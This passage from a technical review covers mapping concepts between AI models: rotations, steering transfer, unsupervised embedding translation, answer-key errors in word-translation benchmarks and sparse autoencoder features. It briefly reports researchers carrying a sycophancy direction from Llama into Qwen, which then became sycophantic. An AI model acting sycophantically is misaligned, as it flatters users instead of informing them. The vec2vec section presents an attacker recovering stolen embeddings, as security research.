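The rotation still achieved 84 to 85% of what the best linear map did, close to the 92% between language models. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that the transfer itself is good. From classifiers to language models, the high ratio also results partly from the fitting procedure. With fewer than 600 anchor pairs, the procedure selected a heavy penalty, which makes the linear map approach a multiple of $YX^\top$, the matrix from which the rotation is computed.

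Transfer worked better between models with more in common. Murphy and Brostow rotated directions between video classifiers of different designs trained on the same set of actions. For actions not used to fit the rotation, the receiving model classified 48 to 68% of clips as the intended action. This fits the prediction that accuracy falls as training data and objectives diverge. But an image classifier differs from a language model in data, type of input and objective, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

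### Common words only

The main tests leave the prediction about rare concepts nearly untested because they covered a favourable part of the vocabulary. A word had to be among the 40,000 most frequent in English, have more than three letters, appear in WordNet and form a single token in all five model families. Only 13,369 words qualified. Czarnowska and colleagues found low accuracy for rare words at ranks 200,000 to 300,000, far outside this range. The published averages also pool all 300 test words, which would hide any drop in accuracy among the rarer ones.

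The SDXL results suggest some caution about concepts outside a small test set. The 55% figure comes from 40 object classes. On 229 further classes, the rotation succeeded in only 26% of images and the best linear map in 32%. Part of the drop must come from the scoring, since each image could now resemble many more classes.

### Borrowed labels and explanations

The lens needs a word for each concept. Sparse autoencoders can find features that no single word describes, but training one and labelling its features takes a lot of computing. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled one model's features and carried the labels to other models in *Atlas-Alignment*. Their "Concept Atlas" is a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features and automatically generated descriptions. They ran 500,000 text passages through Gemma and a second model, recorded how strongly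 each passage activated each feature, and fitted a Procrustes map between the two models. To find the concept of chess in Llama, a researcher picks the atlas feature for chess, maps it to Llama and looks for the Llama features that match it most closely.

In the main retrieval test, Puri and colleagues took 454 Llama features with reliable descriptions. For each one, they generated texts about its concept, ran them through the atlas, mapped the result into Llama and checked how high the original feature ranked. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.97 for the Procrustes map and 0.03 for linear regression. The stated chance level of 0.015 implies that each feature was ranked against only the other 453, which is an easier search than finding one Italian word among 200,000.

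They also steered three models toward ten concepts and had another language model judge whether the output expressed them. Each score is the share of the possible improvement achieved at the best steering strength. Steering one layer scored between 24% and 55%, depending on the model and layer, and steering several layers of Llama together scored 85%. Steering one layer with random directions scored between 1% and 7%. The directions transferred well enough to change what the models wrote about, though ten concepts are a small sample.

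Linear regression did badly in this study, while Murphy and Brostow's linear map, which had a penalty tuned on held-out words, beat the rotation. An atlas with thousands of rarely active features gives an unrestricted map many ways to fit noise, and regression's retrieval scores got worse as the sample grew beyond 10,000 passages. The unrestricted map between English and Italian had failed in a similar way with a noisy dictionary.

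An informal 2026 experiment used one model's explanation tool on another model's features. Anthropic had released verbalisers, language models that are each trained to describe one particular model's internal states in words. The experimenter used ridge regression on 1,000 sentences to fit a map from Qwen to Gemma, carried 45 Qwen features across, and had Gemma's verbaliser explain them. The experimenter then compared text embeddings of these explanations with embeddings of the explanations from Qwen's own verbaliser. The cosine similarity between the two verbalisers' explanations was 0.16 higher for the same feature than the average for different features. Mixing each mapped direction with Gemma's average internal state raised this gap to 0.21.

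One feature, labelled "food and recipes", was explained as the preparation of mushrooms. Only the label and Qwen's own verbaliser gave any reason to doubt this explanation. The error resembles the translation of "killers" as "violentatori", which is also wrong but on the right subject. Because the features came from well-separated topics such as war, music and medicine, an explanation could score well by getting only the topic right. In this experiment, a Procrustes map gave lower similarities than the ridge map.

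Researchers can also train one set of features on both models together, which avoids having to fit a map afterwards. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a shared dictionary of this kind for Llama and Qwen. To carry a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, the researchers found the shared features closest to it in Llama and used their counterparts in Qwen. Qwen then became sycophantic in much the same way. This fits the prediction that joint training helps, though here too the training itself may have created some of the agreement.

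### Why a rotation isn't guaranteed

Training gives two models no direct reason to differ only by a rotation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out what learning to predict does determine. Let $f(x)$ be a model's final internal state after the text $x$, and $g(y)$ its output vector for the word $y$. The model predicts $y$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Suppose that a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. For any two words $a$ and $b$, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both models, and taking logarithms gives

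$$(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)=(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x)$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, choose $d$ pairs of words whose differences point in independent directions in both models. Put the differences side by side as the columns of $L$ and $L'$. The equations combine into $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

$$f'(x)=Af(x),\qquad A=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top$$

An invertible linear map $A$ takes the first model's internal states to the second's. The inverse transpose, $A^{-\top}$, does the same for differences between output vectors, so the inner product of any internal state with any such difference is the same in both models.

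The proof doesn't show that $A$ must be a rotation. Doubling the first coordinate of every internal state and halving the first coordinate of every output vector leaves all predictions the same. But it turns the perpendicular states $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ into $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. Rotations preserve angles, so undoing this change requires a more general linear map.

A linear map between two models is guaranteed only when their predictions are identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make almost the same predictions while no linear map relates their internal states. In their construction, both models become extremely confident in the same answers. All other answers then have such small probabilities that changing which wrong answers lie near the right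 one alters the geometry a lot but barely affects the predictions. They found a similar effect in trained image classifiers. Language models from different families don't predict identically. Researchers also often carry directions between middle layers, but the guarantee concerns the final state. So the success of linear maps is an experimental finding that theory doesn't guarantee.

Murphy and Brostow partly credit normalisation for how well a rotation does. Most language models rescale each internal state to a fixed length before a layer reads it. Stretching the space along one direction would make this rescaling shrink different states by different amounts, and no linear correction could restore the original behaviour. Only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve such a model's function, so the angles between its vectors are not arbitrary.

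This fixes the angles within each model, but the angles could still differ between models. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that they agree because both models learn the same relations from the same world, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, but they don't test this. When they trained classifiers with another operation in place of normalisation, rotations transferred no worse. Like normalisation, though, the only linear changes that operation permits are orthogonal, so the result doesn't distinguish between the possible explanations.

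### Detecting a concept and changing it

If the linear map $A$ from one model's internal states to another's isn't a rotation, steering directions and probes have to be mapped differently. A steering direction $\delta$ is a change in the internal state, so it becomes $A\delta$. A probe $w$ gives a state $h$ the score $w\cdot h$. To give the same score in the other model, it has to become $A^{-\top}w$, because $(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah)=w\cdot h$. For a rotation, $A^{-\top}=A$, so the two rules are the same.

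Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering directions transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts unrelated to the concepts being carried, truthfulness and positive sentiment. For steering, they used the difference between the average states for the two classes, such as true and false answers, and compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. Probes carried from another model kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

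The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. The receiving models' own probes were nearly perfect, so a carried probe could get much worse at separating the classes before its score fell far. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65 to 79% and still led in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

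The difference between detecting a concept and changing it was clearer within a single model. Steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between class averages. A direction carried over from another model may therefore detect lies reliably but work poorly for making a model more honest.

### Why steering works when distances disagree

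A single rotation maps word vectors from one language model to another, even for words not used to fit it, and a rotation preserves every distance. Yet Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues found that distances match poorly across networks. The rotation result and the distance results come from different models, vectors and measures of success.

Their main comparisons paired vision models with language models, but the rotation did best between two language models. On the version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal, lens vectors from language models of different families score 0.78 in late layers, while those from classifiers and language models score 0.34. When Murphy and Brostow also compared vision with language, without any paired training, the rotation recovered only a fifth of the receiver's own effect. Both lines of research therefore find partial agreement between vision and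 language models.

The vectors also differ. The distance tests used internal states for individual images and captions, and each state reflects everything in its image or caption. A lens vector stands for one word and is averaged over hundreds of passages, which removes much of the effect of any particular context. In Qwen3-VL, ordinary states for image patches, averaged over captioned photographs, shared no detectable geometry with language models, but lens vectors did, with a correlation of 0.33 between the two sets of word similarities. For the plain classifiers, however, ordinary states aligned about as well as lens vectors, so the choice of vectors can't explain the whole difference.

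Steering is also a more forgiving test than comparing distances. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) carried emotion directions derived from text between models that handle both images and text, using maps fitted on images. For the pairs with the weakest match, the carried directions had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the receiving model's own directions, but they still steered selectively toward or away from the intended emotion. A direction with a cosine of 0.25 has a quarter of its length along the receiving model's own direction, and the rest may have little effect if the model is insensitive to it. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

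Murphy and Brostow's rotation also leaves much unmatched. Its fit between language models in late layers averages 0.77, where 1 would be exact and shuffled word pairs give 0.40. Even after the best uniform change of scale, a fit of 0.77 leaves $1-0.77^2$, or about 41%, of the vectors' total squared length unexplained, on the same words used for fitting. Errors of that size would lower the score in a strict comparison of distances, but steering toward "dog" can still succeed despite them.

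Shi and colleagues argue that neighbours, spanning trees and distances are different criteria of alignment, so models can meet one without meeting another. Successful steering is a further criterion, but it is little guide to side effects. When researchers applied each model's own lens vector for the same word in two language models from different families, the resulting changes in other words had a rank correlation of only 0.44 to 0.51. A researcher who has measured a direction's side effects in one model therefore has to measure them again in the next.

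## Matching without known pairs, and checking the match

Carrying a direction between models usually relies on anchor pairs, such as the same word or passage in both models. In 2020, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a case without such pairs. A language model becomes fluent in English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, by training on plenty of text in each. No text exists in both languages, and no person speaks both. The model presumably understands enough to translate, but it isn't clear how anyone could train it to do so.

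The usual training method rewards the answers that people prefer. A judge who can't read Klingon can only pick the translation that sounds better, so training would reward plausible translations over correct ones. Letting two copies of the model argue in front of the judge doesn't help much. If one claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other "minor success", the evidence for either is spread thinly over many sentences, and the meaning of each sentence depends on other disputed words.

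Christiano mainly wants to know how to get an AI system to tell people what it has learned when they can't check the answer. The model has learned intuitions about Klingon that fit the data, but it can't justify them step by step. He expects this to become common. For example, a model might predict that a business plan will make money, and its users would have to either trust the prediction or do without it. Hiring experts to check won't help once models have learned things that no person knows.

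Christiano tentatively proposed training a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases in English. A person reads the explanations and guesses the next word of a Klingon text, and training rewards the helper when the guesses improve. One reader pointed out that the explanations could lead the person to the right guess without teaching them what the text means. If the text is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could describe the text as being about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, or just give away the next word. Christiano had already conceded that the scheme depends on favouring the right kind of helper from the start, and that he had no credible general way to do this. For translation, he thought a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain terms might be enough.

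Another reader suggested that two models each write a whole dictionary and a judge decide which is more useful for a random passage. Christiano replied that dictionaries leave out most of what a translator knows, and that the best test of usefulness is predicting the next word, which leads back to the helper. A third idea was to have the model complete a sentence like "Researchers analysed this phrase and concluded that it means...". But this predicts what human researchers would conclude, which may be less than the model knows.

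When Christiano considered the published methods for translating without parallel text, he also doubted that they use everything a model understands, and noted that they can't express uncertainty about a hard phrase. The methods do show that it is sometimes possible to find a translation without a bilingual speaker. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Gruber, 2022) proves for two simplified models of language that translation error falls as the language becomes more complex and as the two languages share more subject matter.

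### vec2vec

A text-embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of such vectors but doesn't know the passages or which model embedded them. Their method, vec2vec, maps the vectors into the space of a model the attacker has. It is trained on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other.

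Two small networks, one per model, carry the embeddings into a shared space. A common network processes them there, and two more small networks carry the result out into either model's space. Discriminators try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, as in the early work on word translation, and they do this in the shared space as well as in the output. Training also imposes three further requirements:

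- An embedding sent into the shared space and back out to its own model should return unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return unchanged too.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between embeddings, which are the entries of the Gram matrix.

In one test, P@1 fell from 91% to zero when the team dropped the round trip, the inner products or the discriminators in the shared space.

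Three of the five main models descend from the same earlier network, BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly with no translation at all. The informative results are those between unrelated models:

| Test passages | Candidates | P@1, lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the training source | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
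| New passages, to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

Jha and colleagues cite their results on tweets and medical records as evidence that the translation extends to new kinds of text. The tweet results support this, but P@1 on medical records was 14% or lower in nine of the 14 tests. The drop may be partly because the records are hard to tell apart, since even two of the BERT models, whose embeddings normally match without translation, matched only 59% of them.

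The search is also fragile. Only three of 15 random starts reached 80% for two unrelated models, compared with 14 of 15 for two related ones. P@1 was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one model instead of a million, but 81% with 50,000. The main results come from the best of several starts. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reran vec2vec on the same source of text and averaged over all runs. On average, 41% of wrong candidates were closer than the right one, compared with 50% for guessing. The adversarial search for English–Finnish had failed in the same way, even though a usable rotation existed.

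### mini-vec2vec

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the discriminators with clustering and a rotation. It first centres each space and scales every vector to length one. It then sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and matches the two sets of clusters by comparing the similarities between clusters within each set.

For example, suppose the first model has three clusters, with a cosine of 0.6 between sport and politics, 0.3 between politics and cooking, and 0.1 between sport and cooking. The second model has the same clusters without names, and the cosines are 0.62 between A and C, 0.28 between A and B, and 0.12 between B and C. A must be politics because the two highest cosines both involve it, so C is sport and B is cooking. If sport and politics had been equally similar to cooking, we could not have used the cosines to tell them apart.

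For more clusters, the program looks for the matching $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

where $S^A_{ij}$ is the cosine between clusters $i$ and $j$ in the first model and $S^B$ is the same table for the second. Twenty clusters can be matched in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways, so the program starts from a random matching and swaps clusters as long as the sum improves. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times, because any single result may be wrong.

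Each passage now has 600 coordinates, which are its cosines with the 20 matched cluster centres from each of the 30 repetitions. Each coordinate means roughly the same thing in both models. For every passage in the first model, the program finds the 50 passages in the second with the most similar coordinates and treats their average embedding as its partner. A Procrustes rotation fitted on these artificial pairs gives a rough map. To improve it, the program applies the map, averages the 50 nearest neighbours of each mapped embedding to form new pairs, and fits the rotation again. A final round uses 500 larger groups in place of single passages.

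P@1 was 96% or higher for every pair of models. A run used about 26,000 passages per model and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. The mapped embeddings had an average cosine of only 0.49 to 0.71 with their true counterparts, so a loose fit was enough to pick the right passage out of 8,192. For one pair, runs often ended in a worse solution until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. This still happened occasionally afterward, with P@1 around 90% in those runs.

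The method assumes that both sets of passages come from the same source, even though no passage appears in both. The clusters can correspond only if both sets cover the same subjects in similar proportions, and Klingon speakers might not write about the same things as English speakers.

Schnaus and colleagues tried a harder case, matching images with captions, using models that had each trained on only images or only text. They kept the clusters but used a better search for the matching, then refined the rotation by pairing each image with one caption in large random batches. On average, 15.4% of wrong captions were closer to an image than its own caption, or about 1,500 in a collection of 10,000. The figure was 22.3% for mini-vec2vec, close to 50% for vec2vec, and 0.06% for CLIP, which had trained on 400 million pairs. Schnaus and colleagues' map still sorted photographs into ten classes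 with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When the captions came from a different dataset than the images, the 15.4% figure rose to 23.6%.

These maps find the right region but usually not the right item. They are also a good starting point for adding a few known pairs. For one combination of models, other methods needed 100 to 500 known pairs to do as well as this method did with none.

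### What unpaired data can't determine

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a limit on what unpaired data can reveal. It applies to whitened embeddings, which have an average of zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. If $x$ is such an embedding and $Q$ is any rotation, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Qx]=Q\,\mathbb{E}[x]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(Qx)(Qx)^\top]=Q\,I\,Q^\top=I$$

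The average and the covariances (the first and second moments) are therefore the same after every rotation, so they cannot be used to identify the correct rotation between two models.

Whitening removes the differences in variance between directions, which could help match the two spaces. Without whitening, a researcher could match the direction of greatest variance in one space with that in the other, then the direction of second-greatest variance, and so on. Even if the two spaces had exactly the same shape, this would not determine the sign of each direction, leaving $2^k$ possible maps in $k$ dimensions.

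If two $k$-dimensional spaces differ only by a rotation or reflection, $k$ known pairs with linearly independent vectors determine the orthogonal map between them, because two linear maps that agree on those vectors agree everywhere. With one pair fewer, two orthogonal maps fit, and they differ by a reflection. Embeddings with 768 dimensions therefore need at least 768 pairs if the pairs are the only evidence, and more in practice because real pairs never match exactly.

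Clusters can reveal the rotation without known pairs because they give the cloud structure beyond its first two moments. If the embeddings formed a perfectly round, bell-shaped cloud, it would look the same after any rotation, and no amount of unpaired data would reveal the rotation. Real embeddings lie between these extremes, so success depends on the particular models.

Balestriero and LeCun tested this by running the method of Schnaus and colleagues unchanged with their own text model, which they had trained to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image. Without known pairs, the map put the correct class among its top five for 64% of photographs from 100 classes, compared with 48% for a language model about 70 times larger. A language model of the same size as theirs, trained on the same texts to predict the next word, failed in half its runs. On a smaller collection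 of about 15,000 images and 15,000 unrelated captions, their text model ranked the right caption first for 16% of test images, compared with at most 0.3% for other text models. However, the two sides were not fully independent, because a captioning program that uses CLIP to process images had written most of the training descriptions.

Without known pairs, researchers also have to decide which run to trust. In six comparisons with these text models, the run that scored best on the method's own objective was also the most accurate of five. With three or more systems, researchers can check whether mapping the first to the second and then to the third gives the same result as mapping the first directly to the third. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, choose among candidate rotations between people's brain scans in this way. But this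 check misses the error if every map to and from one system scrambles that system's concepts in the same way.

Neither check shows whether the best run is any good. Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA predicts well which models they can align, but computing it requires known pairs. They say that judging whether two spaces can be aligned from unpaired data alone is an open problem.

### When the answer key is wrong

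Even with known pairs, a score is only as reliable as the list of correct answers. Most of the word-translation results came from the MUSE dictionaries, which Conneau and colleagues released, and *Comparable Corpora* (2025) still describes much of the work as using them. A program compiled these dictionaries, and nobody corrected them by hand. For *Lost in Evaluation* (2019), Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard had speakers of German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi review the test words, which took more than 40 hours.

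About a quarter of the entries were proper names. A name refers to someone or something but has little meaning to translate, and its vector depends heavily on which articles mention it. The German and Danish tests shared 279 names, and the same method got 89% right for German and 51% for Danish. With German and English vectors trained on less similar text, accuracy fell from 69% to 64% on ordinary nouns, but from 83% to 38% on names.

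For Procrustes maps fitted on a dictionary, removing the names lowered P@1 from 81.7% to 73.4% for English–Spanish and raised it from 33.6% to 37.7% for English–Hindi. The gap between the two language pairs shrank from 48 points to 36, so names had accounted for about a quarter of it. Removing them also changed which method scored highest for Arabic.

The second problem was translations missing from the test dictionary. For Bulgarian, a map fitted directly to the CSLS score beat the dictionary-based method of Artetxe and colleagues by 6.7 points, even with names excluded from the test. Only the first method was scored as correct on 125 of the 1,125 words, and only the second on 50. A manual check found that in 54% of the 125 cases, both methods gave valid translations, but the test dictionary listed only one form of the word, such as "joke" without "the joke". In another 19%, it lacked a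 synonym or a whole sense. For "bench", it listed one common Bulgarian word but not another.

Only 27% of the 125 cases were real errors by the second method, and half of the 50 cases were real errors by the first. The paper reports a corrected gap of 0.1 points, but its percentages give $(0.27\times125-0.5\times50)/1125$, or about 0.8 points. Either way, most of the apparent advantage disappears. Automatically adding missing word forms reduced the gap only from 6.7 to 6.5 points.

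In lists of model concepts and their human labels, some labels are probably easy to match for reasons unrelated to meaning, and many features could reasonably have several labels. A program that marks "canine" wrong because the list has only "dog" would make a good map look bad. Before comparing two methods, researchers should read a sample of the answers on which the methods differ.

### Five tests for a concept map

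Past work on cross-lingual alignment suggests, again by analogy, five tests that a map between a model's concepts and human ones should pass. The tests don't depend on the analogy.

The first is to score the map on categories of concept that were not used to fit it. Czarnowska and colleagues found that about 20% of the MUSE test words were forms of a word in the training dictionary, in the way that "walked" is a form of "walk". A random split of concepts has the same weakness, since "dog" may land in the training set and "puppy" in the test set. Fitting on food, furniture and emotions and testing on animals would expose a map that works only close to its anchors. But a failure could mean either that the spaces differ for animals or that the anchors don't cover the directions along which animals vary, as with the map fitted near "multivitamins". Adding a few animals to the anchors would help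 to tell these apart, because the score should recover quickly if the spaces match.

Researchers should also report scores separately for common and rare concepts, and for labels with one sense and with several. This would reveal failures that a good average hides. Separating common from rare concepts requires an estimate of how often each one occurred in training, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models. The groups also need to be large, because a score of 80% on 20 rare concepts is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 58% and 92%.

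A third test is to refit the map on shuffled pairs, repeating every choice made for the real map, including the choice of layer. This control, which is also used to correct similarity scores between networks, detects maps flexible enough to fit anything. A map that finds only the right general region would still score well above this control, so a second shuffle should swap labels within categories, such as "ocelot" and "leopard". If refitting on these swapped pairs barely lowers the score on the original pairs, the map has learned categories rather than individual concepts. Neither shuffle would detect a consistent labeling error, such as a "wolf" label that actually tracks snow.

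The map also needs the option of returning no match, along with test cases where that is the right answer. One way to create these cases is to delete the known labels of some concepts from the list of candidates. Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 features have no human counterpart. A map that always returns a match gives all 300 a false label. If a similarity threshold lets through 90% of the features with a counterpart and 20% of the others, the map gives 690 labels, of which at least 60 are false. The threshold cuts these false labels from 30% of the total to about 9%, but it also leaves 70 real matches unlabelled. Deleted labels may be easier to detect than real gaps, though, because people may struggle to recognise a concept they have no word for.

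The last test is causal. If a direction means "ocelot", steering with it should make the model write about ocelots. This rules out directions that accompany a concept without affecting the output. An imprecise match can still pass, so the test should compare the direction's effect on "ocelot" with its effects on "leopard" and "jaguar", and with the effects of random directions of the same size. A correct match can also fail, because a direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly.

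Of the five tests, only the causal test can be run on a single concept without a list of correct answers, but somebody still has to judge the output. People can recognise a paragraph about ocelots, but in Christiano's case the steered model would write in Klingon, and nobody could tell whether the test had succeeded.

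## Rare and ambiguous concepts inside AI models

One prediction from word translation was that concept maps would do much worse on rare concepts and on labels with several senses, even between two good models. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) tested both conditions by mapping pictures onto words. The maps did worse on names with more senses, as predicted, but better on rare names than on common ones.

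### Rare names that matched better than common ones

They compared 14 vision models with 14 language models, all now several generations old. They represented each concept, such as a kind of tool or tree, by averaging a vision model's vectors over more than 100 photographs. They represented the concept's name by averaging a language model's vectors over Wikipedia sentences that contain the name. They then fitted a Procrustes map on 70% of 5,942 concepts and tested it on the rest, matching each concept against 79,059 candidate names.

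The best pair, the image classifier ResNet152 and Meta's language model OPT-30B, had a P@100 of 64.1%, compared with 0.15% for random guessing. A correct name ranked in the top ten for about a third of the concepts and first for about one in twenty. ResNet152 was trained on photographs that people had sorted into categories, so some human concepts may have entered through the labels. A vision model trained only to fill in hidden patches of photographs still reached about 55%. For pictures of a carabiner, that model's five nearest names were, in order, "clamp", "wrench", "screwdriver", "socket wrench" and "carabiner".

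The map also extended to kinds of words it had not been fitted on, but only roughly. When it was fitted only on nouns and tested on verbs, the best pair had a P@100 of 61.2% and a P@1 of zero. The verb test used a much shorter list of 1,690 candidates, for which random guessing would give a P@100 of about 6%.

The next table gives P@100 for ResNet152 with the largest language model of each family, by the number of senses a name has and by its frequency rank in Wikipedia.

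| Names tested | BERT | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sense | 47.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 57.2% |
| Two or three senses | 29.7% | 34.9% | 35.5% | 39.6% |
| Four or more senses | 23.6% | 22.8% | 21.3% | 25.4% |
| 10,000 most frequent | 25.0% | 22.1% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| Ranks 10,000 to 100,000 | 44.8% | 50.4% | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| Beyond rank 100,000 | 43.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

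The reversal probably occurs because common words tend to have more senses than rare terms such as "socket wrench," which has only one. Photographs of palm trees show only trees, but the vector for "palm" also reflects sentences about hands, much as the vector for "bank" blends its two senses.

Rare names can look easier than common ones if fewer of them are ambiguous, even when rarity itself always lowers scores. In an invented example, names with one sense score 60% when common and 50% when rare, while names with many senses score 25% when common and 15% when rare. If 90% of common names but only 10% of rare names have many senses, common names average 28.5% and rare names average 46.5%.

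Li and colleagues did not sort names by frequency and number of senses at once, so this explanation is an inference. Differences between language models give it some support. From GPT-2 to OPT, the score rose by 15 points for the rarest names but by less than three for the most frequent. A larger model trained on more text has learned more about rare things such as carabiners, but a frequent name such as "palm" still has two meanings. With the two weaker models, BERT and GPT-2, the rarest names also scored slightly lower than those in the middle band, which may be a small effect of rarity itself.

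Other differences between the groups may contribute. Common names are often broad, and concepts with more varied photographs scored lower (58.4%, against 70.5% for the least varied). Sense counts were available for only about 280 of the roughly 2,160 names in each test. In Peng and Søgaard's multilingual models, by contrast, the group of words that aligned better was both more frequent and more ambiguous.

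The test also excluded the most difficult rare concepts. Every name occurred at least five times in Wikipedia, and every concept had plenty of photographs. Many rare names were phrases, and a language model can infer much of the meaning of "socket wrench" from "wrench". The result therefore leaves open whether concepts with very little evidence map well, but it does show that frequency is a poor measure of difficulty and that a fair test of rarity has to compare names with the same number of senses.

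### Pictures and text without known pairs

Li and colleagues also tried to find the map without known pairs, using methods from word translation, but all of them failed. When they started from a map fitted on known pairs, with some noise added to it, the search recovered the original map. So a usable map existed, as it had for English and Finnish, but the search couldn't find it from scratch.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, had more success with a smaller task. They averaged the pictures in each of ten categories, such as cats and airplanes, then looked for the way to assign ten names so that similarities between the names best matched similarities between the averages. A computer can try all 3.6 million assignments. With the vision model DINOv2, up to 80% of the names were right on one collection of images and 100% on another. Two faster searches, which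 can miss the best assignment, averaged 34% and 38% in a test where the best assignment was always entirely correct. Accuracy fell with more categories, and the larger sets that still worked were ones the team had selected using the correct answers.

*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) made this kind of matching more stable by using only the rank order of the similarities. This fits the finding by You and colleagues that models agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are. In 2026, Schnaus and colleagues matched individual pictures and captions instead of category averages. With one combination of models, their map sorted 69.1% of photographs into the correct category out of ten, compared with 37.3% for the earlier method.

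Yin, Mao and colleagues made the largest improvement in November 2026, in *From Pairwise to Collective*, by using several models on each side. They ran seven vision models on the same pictures and three text models on the same captions, which doesn't require knowing which caption belongs to which picture. They joined the seven vectors for each picture end to end and compressed them to 768 numbers, then did the same for the captions. They fitted a single rotation between the two pooled spaces and converted it into a separate map for each of the 21 pairs of models.

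They counted a run as a failure if, on average, more than 5% of the wrong captions were closer to a picture than the correct one. When they aligned each pair of models separately, 68 of 105 runs failed. With pooling, none did, and the average share of closer wrong captions fell from 14.6% to 1.0%. Maps fitted on 41,391 known pairs averaged 0.4%. The gap between pooling and known pairs was larger when the map had to pick the exact caption. The correct caption ranked first among 5,000 for 22% of pictures with pooling, compared with 36% with known pairs. The methods of Conneau and of Artetxe failed in every run, even in the pooled spaces.

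Pooling didn't help with radiology images or molecules, where the results stayed near chance. The search gave wrong maps better scores than maps fitted on known pairs, so a longer search wouldn't have solved the problem.

Yin and colleagues also made progress on recognising bad maps without known pairs. They checked whether maps between other models matched the same pictures with the same captions. On 161 maps, this check ranked a random successful map above a random failed one 97% of the time. However, a cutoff chosen on one collection rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another. Their main scores are averages over everyday photographs, so we can learn little from them about rare concepts.

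### Why a rare concept may get no feature

Unlike a test on names, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. For an internal state $h$ of the model, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

Here $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed state. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero; in the common TopK version, it keeps only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the matrices to minimize the average of $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than dimensions.

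The autoencoder is trained to minimise its average error over all tokens, and a rare concept contributes very little to that average. Suppose "ocelot" occurs once in 10 million tokens, and a feature for it would reduce the squared error by 1 each time. Suppose also that "cat" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and splitting its feature into one for kittens and one for adult cats would reduce the error by only 0.01 each time. The split would still reduce the total error ten times as much as the ocelot feature. When the number of features is limited, training therefore favours the split, and the autoencoder has to represent ocelots with other features, such as those for wild cats and spots.

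Even when a sparse autoencoder has a feature available for a rare concept, it learns that feature slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for the same error, the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. So the average update is a thousand times smaller for a feature active once in a million tokens than for one active once in a thousand. The paper proposes a training rule that removes this dependence on frequency.

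In 2024, Anthropic used three sparse autoencoders for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, to measure how a concept's frequency affects whether it gets its own feature. A concept was more likely than not to have one once its frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of features in use, which was about 12 million in the largest autoencoder. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion features in use.

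We would expect roughly this relation if a dictionary's features covered the most common concepts first. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a dictionary with ten times as many features should reach concepts about a tenth as common.

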